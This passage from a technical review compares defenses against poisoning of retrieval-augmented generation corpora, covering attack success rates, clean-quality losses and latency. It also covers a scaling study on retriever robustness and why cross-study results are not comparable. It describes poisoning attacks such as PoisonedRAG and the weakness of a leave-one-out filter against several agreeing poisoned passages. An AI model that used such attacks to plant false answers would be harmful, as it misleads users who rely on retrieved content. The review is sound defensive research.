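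| Defense | HotpotQA, F1 | Natural Questions, exact match | MS MARCO, ROUGE-L | Answer attack success, HotpotQA | Seconds per query, mean (range over datasets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.440 ± 0.026 | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 0.235 ± 0.017 | 88.2% | |
| GRADA | 0.251 ± 0.130 | 0.150 ± 0.070 | 0.251 ± 0.045 | 5.5% | 0.90 (0.63–1.14) |
| GMTP | 0.300 ± 0.078 | 0.100 ± 0.000 | 0.245 ± 0.012 | 6.4% | 14.60 (11.25–17.82) |
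| RAGuard | 0.431 ± 0.013 | 0.175 ± 0.035 | 0.235 ± 0.018 | 38.0% | 118.17 (95.61–148.74) |
| ProGRank | 0.304 ± 0.009 | 0.225 ± 0.106 | 0.202 ± 0.101 | 1.1% | 4.73 (4.58–4.92) |

On HotpotQA, the three defenses that stopped most attacks also lost 31% to 43% of the clean F1 score. RAGuard kept nearly all of it but let more than a third of attacks succeed. Each HotpotQA question draws on several passages, so demoting a single legitimate one can spoil the answer.

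ProGRank's gain on Natural Questions, from 0.175 to 0.225, is probably noise. The means and spreads in that column match what two runs per system would produce, with scores of 0.15 and 0.30 for ProGRank and 0.15 and 0.20 for the undefended system. If so, the whole gain comes from one higher-scoring run. The drop on MS MARCO is also well within the spread.

These times cover the whole system, and there is no time for an undefended system to subtract from them. The GRADA paper reports an overhead of only 0.05 seconds, so most of GRADA's 0.90 seconds here probably went to retrieving passages and writing the answer. If so, ProGRank adds about four seconds. It runs 20 times for each of 50 candidates, which takes 1,000 forward and backward passes per query. Yin and colleagues suggest testing only the top-ranked candidates, and testing eight would take 160 passes.

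Batching may also shorten RAGuard's two minutes. With five retrieved passages, RAGuard generates six answers before the final one, and Kumar and colleagues estimate that this could cut the time to about that of two generations.

### Do larger models and more data remove the trade-off?

A developer who wants both robustness and clean quality could try a larger model or more training data. Liu and colleagues tested both in a 2025 scaling study, training English retrievers from BERT models of 0.5 to 82 million parameters on 30,000 to 480,000 query-passage pairs. They ran similar experiments in Chinese.

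They measured clean quality by the contrastive loss on test queries, with 256 random passages as the wrong answers. For robustness to attack, they used synonyms to raise nine lower-ranked documents for each of 1,000 queries and measured the loss on the altered lists. They then fitted curves of the form

loss = (M / size)^μ + δ

where size is the number of parameters or training pairs, M and μ are fitted constants, and δ is the loss that remains however large the model or dataset becomes.

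With standard training, robustness to attack generally improved with scale, but too erratically for a curve to fit. Adversarial training made the models more robust at every size and made the trend smooth. The fit explained 91% of the variation with model size and over 99% of the variation with data size. The fitted curves for the adversarially trained models give these reductions in loss:

| Change | Clean loss falls by | Loss under attack falls by |
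|---|---|---|
| Doubling the model, from 41 to 82 million parameters | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| Doubling the data, from 240,000 to 480,000 pairs | 0.012 | 0.012 |

A larger model mainly improves clean quality, while more data improves clean quality and robustness about equally. The losses themselves are less reliable than these changes, because the two sets of curves give quite different losses for the largest model trained on the most data.

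Additional training data does not have to be labeled by people. Models trained on queries written by a language model were nearly as robust on unseen BEIR datasets as models trained on human labels.

Liu and colleagues estimate that beating a leading 7-billion-parameter retriever by 10% on both clean quality and robustness would take a 175-billion-parameter model and ten times the training data. That estimate extends their curves to a model about 2,000 times larger than any they trained.

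They also compared training methods at a fixed model and data size:

- Standard training, with random wrong answers, gave the worst robustness.
- Adding hard wrong answers found by BM25 improved both robustness and clean quality.
- Training on randomly corrupted documents gave more robustness than hard wrong answers did, but lower clean quality.
- Adversarial training gave the most robustness, with poor clean quality.

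The last result seems to contradict the PIAT study, since both studies base their adversarial training on the idea of boundary error. However, PIAT trained rerankers, and the scaling study kept the total amount of data constant, so adversarial examples replaced a quarter or half of the ordinary ones. Some of the loss in clean quality may come from having less ordinary data rather than from the adversarial examples.

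Liu and colleagues then tried adjusting the balance during training. Their method, Pareto training, minimizes

ω × robustness loss + (1 − ω) × clean loss

and updates ω at each step by

new ω = ω − 0.1 × (clean loss / robustness loss − 1/ω₀)

where ω₀ is the starting weight, and ω always stays between 0 and 1. If the clean loss becomes too large relative to the robustness loss, ω falls and the model gives more weight to ordinary ranking. This came close to the best trade-off that the researchers had estimated from the other methods. With a budget of $5,000, they estimate that it makes scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as it is with standard training.

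These results have limited relevance to corpus poisoning, because the attacks edit existing documents. The loss is also a coarse measure of search quality. If 1,000 of MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages outranked the right one, a random sample of 256 would include at least one of them only about 3% of the time. In the comparison of training methods, the robustness score averages performance under attack with performance on unfamiliar datasets, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer attacks succeed.

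### Why the rows cannot be ranked

Differences in experimental setup can affect results as much as the defenses do. When Qian ran SilentRetrieval without a defense, its top-10 hit rate was 86.4% on a collection of 100,000 passages, 81.4% on one million and 74.2% on 21 million. That 12-point drop is slightly larger than the one the small reranker achieved on the 361,000-passage collection.

The number of poisoned passages and the definition of success matter even more. PoisonedRAG reported success on 97% of questions, using five passages per question and counting any response that contained the false answer as a success. Qian inserted one passage, had GPT-4 judge whether the response endorsed the false answer, and measured 48.2%. When Qian instead checked whether the same responses contained the false answer's text, the rate was 64.3%.

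Small candidate pools make clean retrieval easier. Picking five passages at random would find the one relevant passage for 10% of queries in a pool of 50, but for about 0.0002% in the full Natural Questions collection. Results from a small pool therefore don't show how many relevant passages a defense would lose in a search of the full collection.

The same defense can perform very differently in two studies. No attack succeeded against RAGuard's filter in its developers' tests, but Yin and colleagues measured average success rates of 30% to 38%. The filter leaves out one passage at a time, which reveals little if several poisoned passages agree. Kumar and colleagues identify this as the filter's main weakness, and PoisonedRAG inserts five such passages per query. GRADA's clean loss on HotpotQA was 22% in its developers' tests, while Yin and colleagues, using a different measure, found 43%.

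Answer accuracy without an attack is also a poor measure of retrieval quality. Llama 3.1 8B answered 81% of the ShieldRAG test questions correctly without retrieval, so a defense could discard many relevant passages with little effect on accuracy. The same losses would affect accuracy far more on questions about a company's internal documents, which the model has never seen.

Most defenses have settings that trade robustness against retrieval quality, and each row shows only one choice of settings. *RAGPart & RAGMask* reports enough results on FiQA to compare several. Here m is the length of each masked stretch in tokens, and δ is RAGMask's threshold.

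| Setting | Clean success | AdvRAGgen hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 74% | 95% |
| RAGPart, five fragments averaged into one vector | 60% | 7% |
| RAGMask, m = 10, δ = 0.01 | 66% | 7% |
| RAGMask, m = 10, δ = 0.05 | 73% | 28% |
| RAGMask, m = 25, δ = 0.05 | 71% | 9% |
| RAGMask, m = 25, δ = 0.10 | 74% | 22% |

At the same hit rate of 7%, RAGMask keeps six more points of clean success than RAGPart. Masking longer stretches improves the trade-off further. With m = 25 and δ = 0.05, RAGMask loses only three points of clean success and holds the hit rate to 9%. An operator should confirm these settings on other data, since the comparison covers one attack on one dataset. A longer mask may work better against AdvRAGgen's paraphrases than against other kinds of poison.
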